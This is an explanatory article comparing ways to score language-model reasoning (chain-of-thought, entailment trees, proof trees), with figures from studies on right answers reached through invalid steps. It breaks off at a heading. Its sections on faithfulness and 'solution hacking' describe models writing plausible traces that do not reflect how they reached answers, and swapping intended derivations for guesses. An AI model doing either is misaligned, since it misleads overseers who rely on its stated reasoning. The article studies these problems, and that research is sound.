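# Scoring language-model reasoning by its written steps: chain-of-thought, entailment trees and proof trees compared

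## Three ways to write down a line of reasoning

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People use such models for problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and questions whose answers are spread over two documents. Researchers usually measure performance on these problems by final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's final answer matches an answer key. Most models also write out steps before the answer. These steps make up the model's reasoning trace, and a scorer can grade them too.

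The format of a trace strongly affects what a grader can learn from it. A chain-of-thought is a trace in ordinary prose, with no required structure. An entailment tree is a tree of sentences in which a person would typically infer each conclusion from the sentences directly below it. A proof tree is a tree of formal statements in which each step applies a stated rule of logic, so a program can check it.

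### One problem, four solutions

Suppose a model is given four statements: Rex is a beagle, all beagles are dogs, all dogs are mammals, and no mammal is cold-blooded. It must decide whether the claim "Rex is not cold-blooded" is true or false.

The puzzle has the same build as those in PrOntoQA, a dataset that Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated by program in order to study the steps that models write. (Their own example has a cat, Fae, who turns out not to be herbivorous.) The shortest solution is the bare answer, "True". A chain-of-thought might run:

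> Rex is a beagle, and beagles are dogs, so Rex is a dog. Dogs are mammals, so he is a mammal too. No mammal is cold-blooded. So Rex is not cold-blooded, and the answer is "true".

The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), who used it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* to mean a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They obtained these chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The format doesn't require the model to state which sentences support which. The word "so" marks some of these links, and the reader has to infer the rest.

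An entailment tree makes the support explicit. Each given sentence gets a number, and each step names the sentences it uses:

```
sent1: Rex is a beagle.
sent2: All beagles are dogs.
sent3: All dogs are mammals.
sent4: No mammal is cold-blooded.
hypot: Rex is not cold-blooded.
```

sent1 & sent2 -> int1: Rex is a dog.
int1  & sent3 -> int2: Rex is a mammal.
int2  & sent4 -> hypot
```

The notation comes from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 such trees for school science questions. The ampersand means "and", the arrow means "entails", and "int" marks an intermediate conclusion, a new sentence that the model has to write. The given sentences are the leaves of the tree, and the hypothesis, "hypot", is its root.

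A proof tree replaces the sentences with formulas. In first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

```
 1. Beagle(rex)                            premise
 2. ∀x (Beagle(x) → Dog(x))                premise
 3. ∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x))                premise
 4. ∀x (Mammal(x) → ¬ColdBlooded(x))       premise
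 5. Beagle(rex) → Dog(rex)                 universal elimination, 2
 6. Dog(rex)                               implication elimination, 5, 1
 7. Dog(rex) → Mammal(rex)                 universal elimination, 3
 8. Mammal(rex)                            implication elimination, 7, 6
 9. Mammal(rex) → ¬ColdBlooded(rex)        universal elimination, 4
10. ¬ColdBlooded(rex)                      implication elimination, 9, 8
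```

Universal elimination goes from a claim about everything to the same claim about one named thing. Implication elimination derives B from "if A then B" and A. The list has a tree structure, since line 10 rests on lines 8 and 9, line 8 rests on lines 6 and 7, and so on back to the four premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* describes how the logician Gerhard Gentzen drew his proofs as trees, with the target formula at the root and the suppositions at the leaves.

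The three inferences in prose have become six. Saparov and He treat each pair of rules as a single step, modus ponens, and label a step "non-atomic" if it skips an intermediate inference, as in "Rex is a beagle, so Rex is a mammal." Few human readers would object to that step, but a checker that expects one rule per line has to reject it.

### A right answer from premises nobody gave

Now suppose that a model writes this instead:

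> Rex is a beagle, and all beagles are dogs, so Rex is a dog. All dogs are pets, and no pet is cold-blooded. So Rex is not cold-blooded, and the answer is "true".

The answer is right, but the problem never mentions pets, and both of the new claims are false because some dogs are strays and some people keep tortoises. The conclusion still follows from the sentences before it. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring how well a trace is built as an argument, lists nearly the same fault among the method's known failures, an incorrect premise carried forward by logically valid steps. In that case the final answer is wrong, so checking it against an answer key would reveal the failure, but the same check would not reveal the false claims in the Rex example.

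A grader reading the prose may or may not catch it, depending on the instructions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labels the answer and the reasoning separately, so a trace can have an error in its reasoning or not, whether its answer is right or wrong. Under its rules, the error is at the earliest step that asserts something false, and an unsupported but plausible assertion does not automatically count. A grader who follows these rules would fault the pets trace only if they knew about strays or tortoises. If the model had written "all beagles have fur, and nothing with fur is cold-blooded", the same grader might well have accepted it, although the problem gives no more support for that claim.

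The entailment tree gives the model less freedom because its leaves must come from the numbered list, and "all dogs are pets" is not on it. The model can omit the claim, which leaves a gap in the reasoning, or present it as an intermediate conclusion ("sent2 & sent3 -> int2: All dogs are pets"), which a reader can see does not follow. A program that compares the tree with a reference derivation, the correct tree stored in the dataset, will also find that sent4 is missing.

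Comparing a model's tree with a reference tree can mark valid reasoning as wrong. In the Rex example, a model could first conclude that beagles are mammals, because beagles are dogs and dogs are mammals. It could then conclude that no beagle is cold-blooded, because no mammal is, and finally that Rex is not cold-blooded, because he is a beagle. This tree is as good as the one above and has the same leaves, but its intermediate conclusions differ. Dalvi and colleagues treat the reference tree, apart from reorderings, as the only correct one. They call this an approximation, and a reasonable one when the input has few sentences, but the four sentences about Rex already allow two trees.

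Whether a proof tree with a false premise passes depends on who wrote the premises. If the scorer fixed the four formulas in advance, a line reading "∀x (Dog(x) → Pet(x)), premise" fails because it is not on the list. If the model supplied its own premises, the proof checker, a program that accepts a derivation only if every step follows by the permitted rules, will correctly accept the derivation as valid. The checker does not test whether the premises themselves are true.

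### Who can say that a sentence follows

Entailment trees and proof trees both rely on one statement entailing another, but "entail" has two meanings, and who can check a step depends on which meaning is used.

In logic, premises formally entail a conclusion if every interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Alfred Tarski gave this definition in 1936, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* sets it out. An interpretation can give the non-logical words any meaning, but logical words such as "all", "not" and "if" keep theirs. For example, "Rex" could name the number 7, while "beagle" means "prime above 2", "dog" means "odd number", "mammal" means "whole number" and "cold-blooded" means "irrational". The premises are then that 7 is a prime above 2, that all such primes are odd, that odd numbers are whole numbers and that no whole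 number is irrational. These are all true, and so is the conclusion that 7 is not irrational. No choice of meanings can make the premises true and the conclusion false, because the argument doesn't depend on any facts about dogs.

If the problem is reduced to one premise, "Rex is a beagle", the conclusion is no longer formally entailed, because the premise could be true and the conclusion false if "beagle" meant "lizard". Almost any reader would still draw the conclusion because they know what a beagle is, which makes this a case of textual entailment. In the most widely cited definition, by Ido Dagan and collaborators, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true.

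*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) describes how textual entailment differs from formal entailment. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France" for readers who know that Paris is in France, but it does not formally entail it. "Most of the passengers survived" leads readers to infer that some died, though the sentence would still be true if everybody had lived. Conversely, the axioms of arithmetic formally entail theorems that no ordinary reader would infer from them. Korman and colleagues also object to the words "most probably". Someone who learns that John entered a raffle with a million tickets may infer that he most probably lost, yet the text does not entail that he lost. Under their own definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright. They make the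 definition relative to a group of readers, since a chemist can draw inferences from the name of a compound that other people cannot.

Some of their results matter for chains of steps. Textual entailment is not transitive, so each step of a long proof may be obvious while the jump from the first line to the last is not obvious to anyone. This is one reason to use trees, which write out the small steps. But if each step only has to follow "most probably", doubt can also build up along the chain. If three steps each have a 95% chance of holding, independently of one another, the chance that all three hold is only about 86%. Textual entailment is also not monotonic, because further information can cancel it, whereas adding premises never cancels a formal entailment. For example, "Rex is a beagle" supports "Rex is warm-blooded", but not once we learn that Rex is made of porcelain.

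Judging textual entailment therefore requires a reader who understands text as people do, either a person or a language model in a person's place. A program can check formal entailment by comparing each line of a proof with the rule it cites. No program could go through every possible interpretation one at a time, but first-order logic has sound and complete proof systems, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a proof exists exactly when no counterexample does. Human judgement is needed earlier, during formalization, when someone translates ordinary sentences into formulas and has to decide, for example, that line 4 above is what "no mammal is cold-blooded" means.

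### Grounded, valid, useful, faithful

"Good reasoning" covers several properties. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that the field's vocabulary is badly unstandardized. Four terms are enough for most purposes.

A step is *grounded* if the facts it brings in are true or are given in the problem or source. A step that brings in "all dogs are pets", which is neither true nor given, is not grounded. Evaluators disagree about whether to accept facts that are true but not given, such as "beagles have fur". *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, counts the use of outside knowledge as an error.

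A step is *valid* if it follows from the premises and earlier steps it rests on. Which steps count as valid depends on the rules allowed. "All beagles are mammals" follows from sent2 and sent3, but not by modus ponens alone, so Saparov and He call such a step "broadly valid". They reserve "strictly valid" for steps that need only the rules of the reference proof. Some evaluators that Lee and Hockenmaier survey use a much weaker test, which is only that a step not contradict the earlier ones. "All dogs are pets" would pass that test. The survey also has a separate criterion, coherence, which a step fails if it relies on something the trace has not yet mentioned. Many other authors treat this as part of validity.

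A step has *utility* if it helps to reach the conclusion asked for. If "all dogs have ears" were added to the problem, "Rex has ears" would be a grounded and valid step, but a useless one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not count true but irrelevant statements as errors, while Saparov and He label such steps "misleading". Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two measures of utility, which give opposite results on the pets trace. "Rex is a pet" has no utility when measured as progress along the reference solution, but high utility when measured as the chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

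A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way. The impeccable chain-of-thought about Rex would be unfaithful if the model had answered from a loose association between beagles and warm blood rather than from the syllogism it wrote. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, but that a full account of the computation behind it remained an open question.

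Many authors use "faithful" differently from the definition above, to describe a trace that sticks to its sources. Pham and colleagues give the two senses separate names. Their "process faithfulness" matches the definition above, while their "context faithfulness" covers both groundedness and validity.

A trace can have any one of the four properties and lack the rest. Imagine four models that each write a single line before answering the question about Rex:

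| What the model writes | What it relied on | Grounded | Valid | Useful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All dogs are mammals, so all mammals are dogs." | beagles go with warm blood | yes | no | no | no |
| "All dogs are pets and all pets have names, so all dogs have names." | beagles go with warm blood | no | yes | no | no |
| "Rex wears a collar, so Rex is a mammal." | beagles go with warm blood | no | no | yes | no |
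| "Rex is a tyrannosaur with big teeth, so Rex is cold-blooded." | the name Rex goes with dinosaurs | no | no | no | yes |

The collar line counts as useful because the solution needs the intermediate conclusion "Rex is a mammal", however badly the model reasoned to reach it. In practice, nobody has the second column. A grader sees only the words, which are the same whether or not the model relied on them.

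Groundedness and validity also fail separately in real traces. Pham and colleagues had a language model criticise traces from ten models, then classified the more than 30,000 steps it faulted. On exam questions in logic, at least 98% of the errors were failures of inference, while on questions that require linking facts across several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence. A benchmark built on only one of these kinds of question would therefore provide little information about the other property. In their test set, which human annotators labelled, 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the right answer. This figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use, because they chose test traces on which their model judges had disagreed.

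### What the scorer has to supply

Scoring a bare answer requires only an answer key, which largely explains why this kind of scoring is so common. A chain-of-thought requires a human or model judge to read the steps. An entailment tree requires either a reference derivation to compare it with or a judge, who can assess one small inference at a time. A proof tree requires a proof checker and an agreed set of formal premises.

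Nwadike and colleagues want scorers to use mechanical checks where possible, and accept grading against a rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) built the ProofGrid benchmark on that preference in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Models write many of their proofs in a notation small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks them without a human or model judge. The drawback is that the problems are purely symbolic, so models don't have to translate ordinary language into logic. A checker also examines only what the model wrote, as does an answer key, a judge or a reference tree. To test faithfulness, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

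## What a score based on final answers leaves out

A model can reach a right answer in several ways, and checking the answer against a key doesn't show which one it used. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three. The model may reproduce an answer it memorized from its training data. It may pick the answer by association, because the words of the question and the answer tend to go together (they call this "comprehension"). Or it may reason, which they define as searching for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the question to the answer.

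Well-known benchmarks contain questions of all three kinds. One item in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which hardly anybody could work out without having met the term. An item in CommonsenseQA asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. One option is "populated areas", and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick it. An item in LogiQA describes a preschool programme that improved children's chances at school, and concludes that a similar programme would do the same for all children. The solver has to try several objections to find the flaw, which is that many of the other children may already have had some different schooling.

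Whether a model reasons or recalls depends on its training as well as the type of question. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the training data, recall is enough. Two models can therefore earn the same score on the same questions, one by reasoning and the other by recall.

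They propose examining written steps. In a search, each step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that it cannot search for as long as a hard problem requires unless it writes down intermediate results and continues from them. Outsiders can read those results, but they often cannot access a leading model's internal states.

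This argument shows that accuracy is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not that written steps are strong evidence. A model could recall a whole worked solution just as it could recall an answer, and every step would be valid. Written steps are also not always faithful, as Nwadike and colleagues grant; they treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve. Grading the steps directly establishes only whether the model wrote a sound derivation, which adds little to an accuracy score unless the model often gives right answers without a sound derivation.

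### Right answers with wrong steps

The first large count came from *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. They ignored later steps because their status is debatable. If a model finds x = 2 where x is 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but still rely on the wrong value. Three annotators had to agree on each solution, and two more joined if they didn't. Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions that still lacked agreement, about 30% of the total.

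| Source of the problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, no more than about half of the solutions with right answers had sound steps. The true shares of flawed solutions may be higher than those measured. Annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, so the discarded cases probably contained a higher proportion of flawed solutions.

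Sheng, Lyu and colleagues found a much wider gap in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). Inequality problems normally require a proof, which has no final answer to compare with a key, so they rewrote such problems to have one. A model might have to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b (it is 2), or choose the right sign to put between two expressions. Medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad composed 200 new problems for the test, called IneqMath.

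Sheng and colleagues used one language model to compare final answers with the key and four others to check the written solutions, each for one type of flaw: a general claim resting on a few examples, a gap in the logic, a harmful use of rounded numbers, or a miscalculation. A solution counted as correct overall only if it passed all five judges. The judges' verdicts matched human labels well but not perfectly. xAI's Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% on answers alone to 6.0% overall, OpenAI's o1 from 62.5% to 8.0%, and OpenAI's o3 from 37.0% to 21.0%. The ranking also changed, with Grok 3 mini scoring best on answers and o3 scoring best overall. Raising the limit on output length helped only some models; o3 levelled off at around 31% overall, while o1 stayed at 8.0%.

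On average, only 6.8% of solutions contained a miscalculation, but 85.0% had logical gaps and 59.7% generalized from examples. For instance, a model that has to choose a sign between a + b and 2√(ab) might try a = b = 1, which gives 2 = 2, and then a = 1 and b = 4, which gives 5 > 4. It would then correctly choose "≥" without proving the inequality. Guessing can also score points, since always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 26.0% on the problems that ask for a sign.

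Human graders had reached a similar result on contest mathematics, so the model judges alone can't explain the gap. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) of 455 problems shortlisted for the Olympiad. Among solutions with a right final answer, only 12.5% of o1's and 14.3% of o3-mini's were fully correct, and none of those from o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0 were.

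### The models of 2026

Newer models still show the gap, though its size depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer but replaces the step that the problem was meant to test with a guess, a search or a recalled formula. A panel of model judges found this in 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% of those from Kimi K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8. The share was highest, at 44.1%, for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak baseline. As with IneqMath, the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K3 on plain accuracy (48.1% to 46.9%) but trailed it when hacked solutions were counted as wrong (38.0% to 41.7%).

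Here too, the judges flagged more solutions when problems were harder: 2.2% for easy problems, 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions at the edge of what models can do. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But the rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common. With those error rates, if a model took a shortcut in 10% of its solutions, the judges would flag about 21% of them.

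Some shortcuts are valid arguments. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, listed the primes in that range, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues class this as hacking because the problem called for number theory. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves that the answer is right. The solution is valid and complete, although it doesn't show the skill that the problem's author meant to test.

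*The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from the same exam, counting only false assertions as errors. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. By contrast, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a model critic judged only 12 of 195 right answers (6.2%) to have adequate support, which leaves about 94% without it. The studies used different problems, models and rules for judging the reasoning, so a reader can learn very little from either percentage alone.

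### A count made by program

One way to avoid disputes about rules is to use problems whose every step a program can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) does this with iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school problems. In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

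Because the generator records which quantities depend on which, a program can check each line of a solution. It checks that the solution defines every symbol before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct and that the last line defines the quantity asked for. Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, with solutions that were always valid and had no unneeded steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, most of which were longer than any in training.

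| Operations | Right answers | Of these, with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The rise also appeared in two other training runs. At 23 operations, a second run gave 32% and a run twice as long gave 29%, although the share of right answers varied by about ten percentage points between runs.

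Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 broke the format so badly that the program couldn't parse them, and 14 misused a symbol. None contained an arithmetic error. Most of the rest, 377, used a wrong quantity as an input, and the answer survived by luck. In 234 of these cases the wrong quantity, or the result of the step, happened to have the right value. In one trace the model had to add 7 to the number of organs in an owl and added it to the number of cells instead, but both numbers were 0. In another 119 cases a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20 the wrong value flowed through to an answer that came out right anyway, and in 4 no later step used it. (The remaining 7 traces named a quantity that the problem didn't contain or read a scratch value.)

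An invalid derivation is more likely to reach the right answer by luck in iGSM than elsewhere, because answers can take only 23 values and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary mathematics, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models on synthetic problems to frontier systems. But the general pattern does carry over, and the human labels in Zheng and colleagues show it too. As problems get harder, a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation. In iGSM, this happened even with unambiguous rules and a model trained on no invalid traces.

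They also trained models on deliberately bad traces, including one on traces from other problems. Given a question about the bones of a shark, that model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It solved 82% of problems within the training range without ever writing a valid trace, but most of those problems were short, and it solved only 20% of problems with 15 operations. A model trained to answer without a trace did slightly better, so the mismatched traces apparently didn't help.

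A third model learned from traces in which the first 30% of sentences were scrambled into nonsense. None of its traces could pass the check either, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. Evidently, a trace can help a model find the answer without being a derivation of it.

A model may leave out unneeded steps because its training data did, rather than because it plans. Earlier researchers saw that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the normally trained model. In another test, they changed only the question at the end of a problem. The normally trained model then sometimes included steps towards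 the answer to the old question, and the share of its correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on 20-operation problems.

### In defence of the answer key

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that favours scoring the process, still credits outcome scores with being simple, objective and comparable across models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, human experts and a pair of debating models separately graded physics solutions. The experts and the models agreed on 95.6% of final answers, but they agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79.3% of cases. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. Step scores are subject to all of this disagreement, which checking answers against a key almost entirely avoids.

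The answer key itself can be wrong. Of 99 physics questions that the same researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. But anyone who finds a wrong answer in the key can correct it once for every model, whereas each new reasoning trace has to be graded separately.

Answers can also expose mistakes that a check of the steps misses. The iGSM program checks which quantities go into a step but not how the step combines them. On problems with 23 operations, it passed 109 traces that ended in a wrong answer. It also passed a trace with a wrong answer from a shorter problem, in which the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

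Strict verdicts on steps don't necessarily help to pick out right answers either. In the geometry study, the critic checked 195 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It rejected all the solutions with wrong answers but also 181 of those with right answers, and could not distinguish between the two solutions in 177 of the pairs. On easier material, answer scores and step scores may rise and fall together. Saparov and He found that answer accuracy on PrOntoQA tracked a lenient measure of proof accuracy.

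Final-answer accuracy on fresh problems is a better measure than a score for the written steps if the only question is how often a model solves problems of that type. It is inadequate for other claims, such as that the model can prove its results. Ren and colleagues tested one such claim by telling three strong models not to take shortcuts and allowing them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcut, that share should have risen.

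### Errors that do no harm

Many of the wrong steps in these studies made no difference to the answer, and it isn't obvious that they should lower a model's score. Of the 24 errors behind right answers in the physics study, eight occurred in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies rises or falls when a mute sits on the bridge. It correctly answered "falls", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, when in fact the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

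If only these two count, the rate of bad reasoning behind right answers drops from 16% to about 1%. There is a good case for excusing at least the repaired errors, since a person who notices a mistake and corrects it has reasoned well. Pham and colleagues describe the same thing in traces about supplied documents, where a model goes wrong, partly recognizes the problem and reaches the right conclusion by a sound final step. A rule that fails a trace for any false statement also penalizes models that explore in writing.

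Adding 7 to the wrong zero in the owl problem is a different kind of error. It did no harm there, but it would have made the answer wrong if the owl had had three cells. In the iGSM counts at 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, but only 32% of invalid ones did. The harmless errors were largely of a type that usually leads to a wrong answer, so a score that ignores them will overstate how well the model would do on the next problem. An error should therefore count if the final argument depends on it, even when the answer is right, and need not count if the model has withdrawn it.

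That rule is hard to apply because a grader must decide which steps the conclusion rests on. The physics researchers recorded the first false step to avoid this second, less reliable judgement. An entailment tree or a proof tree records the dependencies, which makes the decision much easier. Another option is to decide in advance which faults matter. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on patients' records, clinicians list what an investigation must not do in each scenario. Under its "defect-free accuracy" measure, an agent gets credit only if its verdict is right and it has done none of those things.

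### Levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues propose that anyone who reports on a model's reasoning should say how strong the evidence is. At Level 0 there is only the final-answer score, along with the settings that produced it, such as the prompt, the length limit and any tools. At Level 1 the researchers also publish traces but do not test them. At Level 2 they check every step and report two figures, where v is 1 if step t of trace j passes and 0 if it fails, T is the number of steps in the trace and N the number of traces:

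```
step validity rate      SVR = (1/N) Σ_j [ (1/T_j) Σ_t v_jt ]
verified solution rate  VSR = (1/N) Σ_j [ Π_t v_jt ]
```

The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes, because it multiplies the step scores and a single zero makes the product zero. The two rates can differ widely. If four ten-step traces each contain one bad step, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is 0%. If three of the traces are flawless and the fourth has four bad steps, the step validity rate is still 90% but the verified solution rate is 75%. Both formulas leave out the final answer, and both count a step that the model later withdrew like any other.

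Where possible, they would add two measurements. The intervention faithfulness rate is the share of deliberate changes to a trace, such as altering an intermediate number, that change the answer as expected. An "anytime profile" gives accuracy at several length limits, which shows whether a model spends more steps on harder problems. They also ask the makers of reasoning benchmarks to release a generator of new problems, a checker and a fixed format for the steps. They think a benchmark that cannot support such checks should be described as a test of task performance.

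Level 2 includes checkers as different as the iGSM program and the IneqMath judges, so two verified solution rates are comparable only if the same kind of checker produced them under the same definition of an error.

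## Free-text chain-of-thought: scoring prose step by step

To score the steps of a chain-of-thought, a grader has to split the prose into steps, work out what each step rests on, label the steps and combine the labels into a number. Each stage involves choices that can change the score, even on a very easy problem. Suppose a school has 18 rulers, 40 pens and 6 boxes of 12 pencils, and gives away 4 rulers, 15 pens and 50 pencils. Asked how many items remain, a model writes:

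> The school has 18 − 4 = 14 rulers left. Six boxes of 12 make 62 pencils. It gives away 50 of them, so 12 pencils remain. It also has 40 − 15 = 25 pens left. That makes 14 + 12 + 25 = 51 items.

Six boxes hold 72 pencils, not 62, so the right answer is 61.

### Where one step ends

Ending a step at every full stop gives five steps here. A more common method ends a step at every blank line, because many models leave one between thoughts, but this makes the whole trace a single step. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when models can stop reasoning early (unrelated to *TRACE*), also lists two others: the model can write a special marker between steps, or a second model can split the trace. It finds no consensus in the literature on what a step is.

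Large-scale labelling of reasoning steps began with PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on the steps of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the dataset, in which line breaks separate the steps, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). According to *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the annotations suggest that paragraph breaks often fall where a solution moves from one subgoal to the next, but few researchers have tested this directly.

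*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides a partial test. It sorted the parts of traces by the kind of thinking they express, and about 82% of paragraphs contained only one kind. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of pieces with only one kind from 73% to 89%, but also raised the number of pieces to label from about 112 to 182 per trace.

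Splitting at blank lines can also cut a piece of code or a long algebraic derivation in two, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury*. Their program therefore ends a step only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. They chose not to use a language model to split the text, because its boundaries change from one run to the next and it may alter the text. *AbductionBench* (2026) does use a model, with instructions to keep any numbering or bullets already in the trace and otherwise to treat each inference as one step.

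Models also differ in how they lay out their prose, which Lee and Hockenmaier put down to the examples used to train them. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the splitting program looked for blank lines. Depending on the model, this mismatch led to the exclusion of anywhere from 0% to 14% of the material. Programs can do better than this. One that looks for numbering, sentence ends and words such as "therefore" came within one step of the human count for 91% of 350 traces in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026). Its boundaries had an F1 score of 0.87 against the human ones. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of the program's boundaries that people also drew, and recall, the share of people's boundaries that the program found.)

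The splitting method matters most for averages. If a grader faults only the claim about 62 pencils, the step validity rate of the school trace is 80% with five steps, 75% if the two sentences about pencils form one step, and 0% if the whole trace is one step. The verified solution rate is 0% in all three cases. Comparing two models' step validity rates is therefore safe only if their steps are similar in size.

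### What a step rests on

The last sentence of the school trace uses results from three earlier sentences, but the model doesn't cite them, so a grader has to reconstruct the links.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, treat finding a step's premises as a separate task. They define the premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify the step. When they asked GPT-4o for the premises of each step in solutions to GSM8K problems, it found 94% of the premises in their reference labels, and 86% of those it named were correct. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 90% and 69%, so it named many steps that weren't needed. Missing a premise is worse than naming an unnecessary one, since it can make a sound step impossible to verify. Models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage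 points more accurately when they checked each step against its premises alone rather than against everything before it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) similarly builds a tree of premises by asking GPT-5 which earlier steps each new step directly relies on.

This method can't recover a premise that the model never wrote down. The total of 51, for instance, assumes that the boxes don't count as items. Most graders would let that pass, but grading rules differ on larger gaps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* excuses an unsupported claim if it is plausible. The benchmark Hard2Verify, described below, gives no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solution has justified Y well enough.

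### Four criteria and their evaluators

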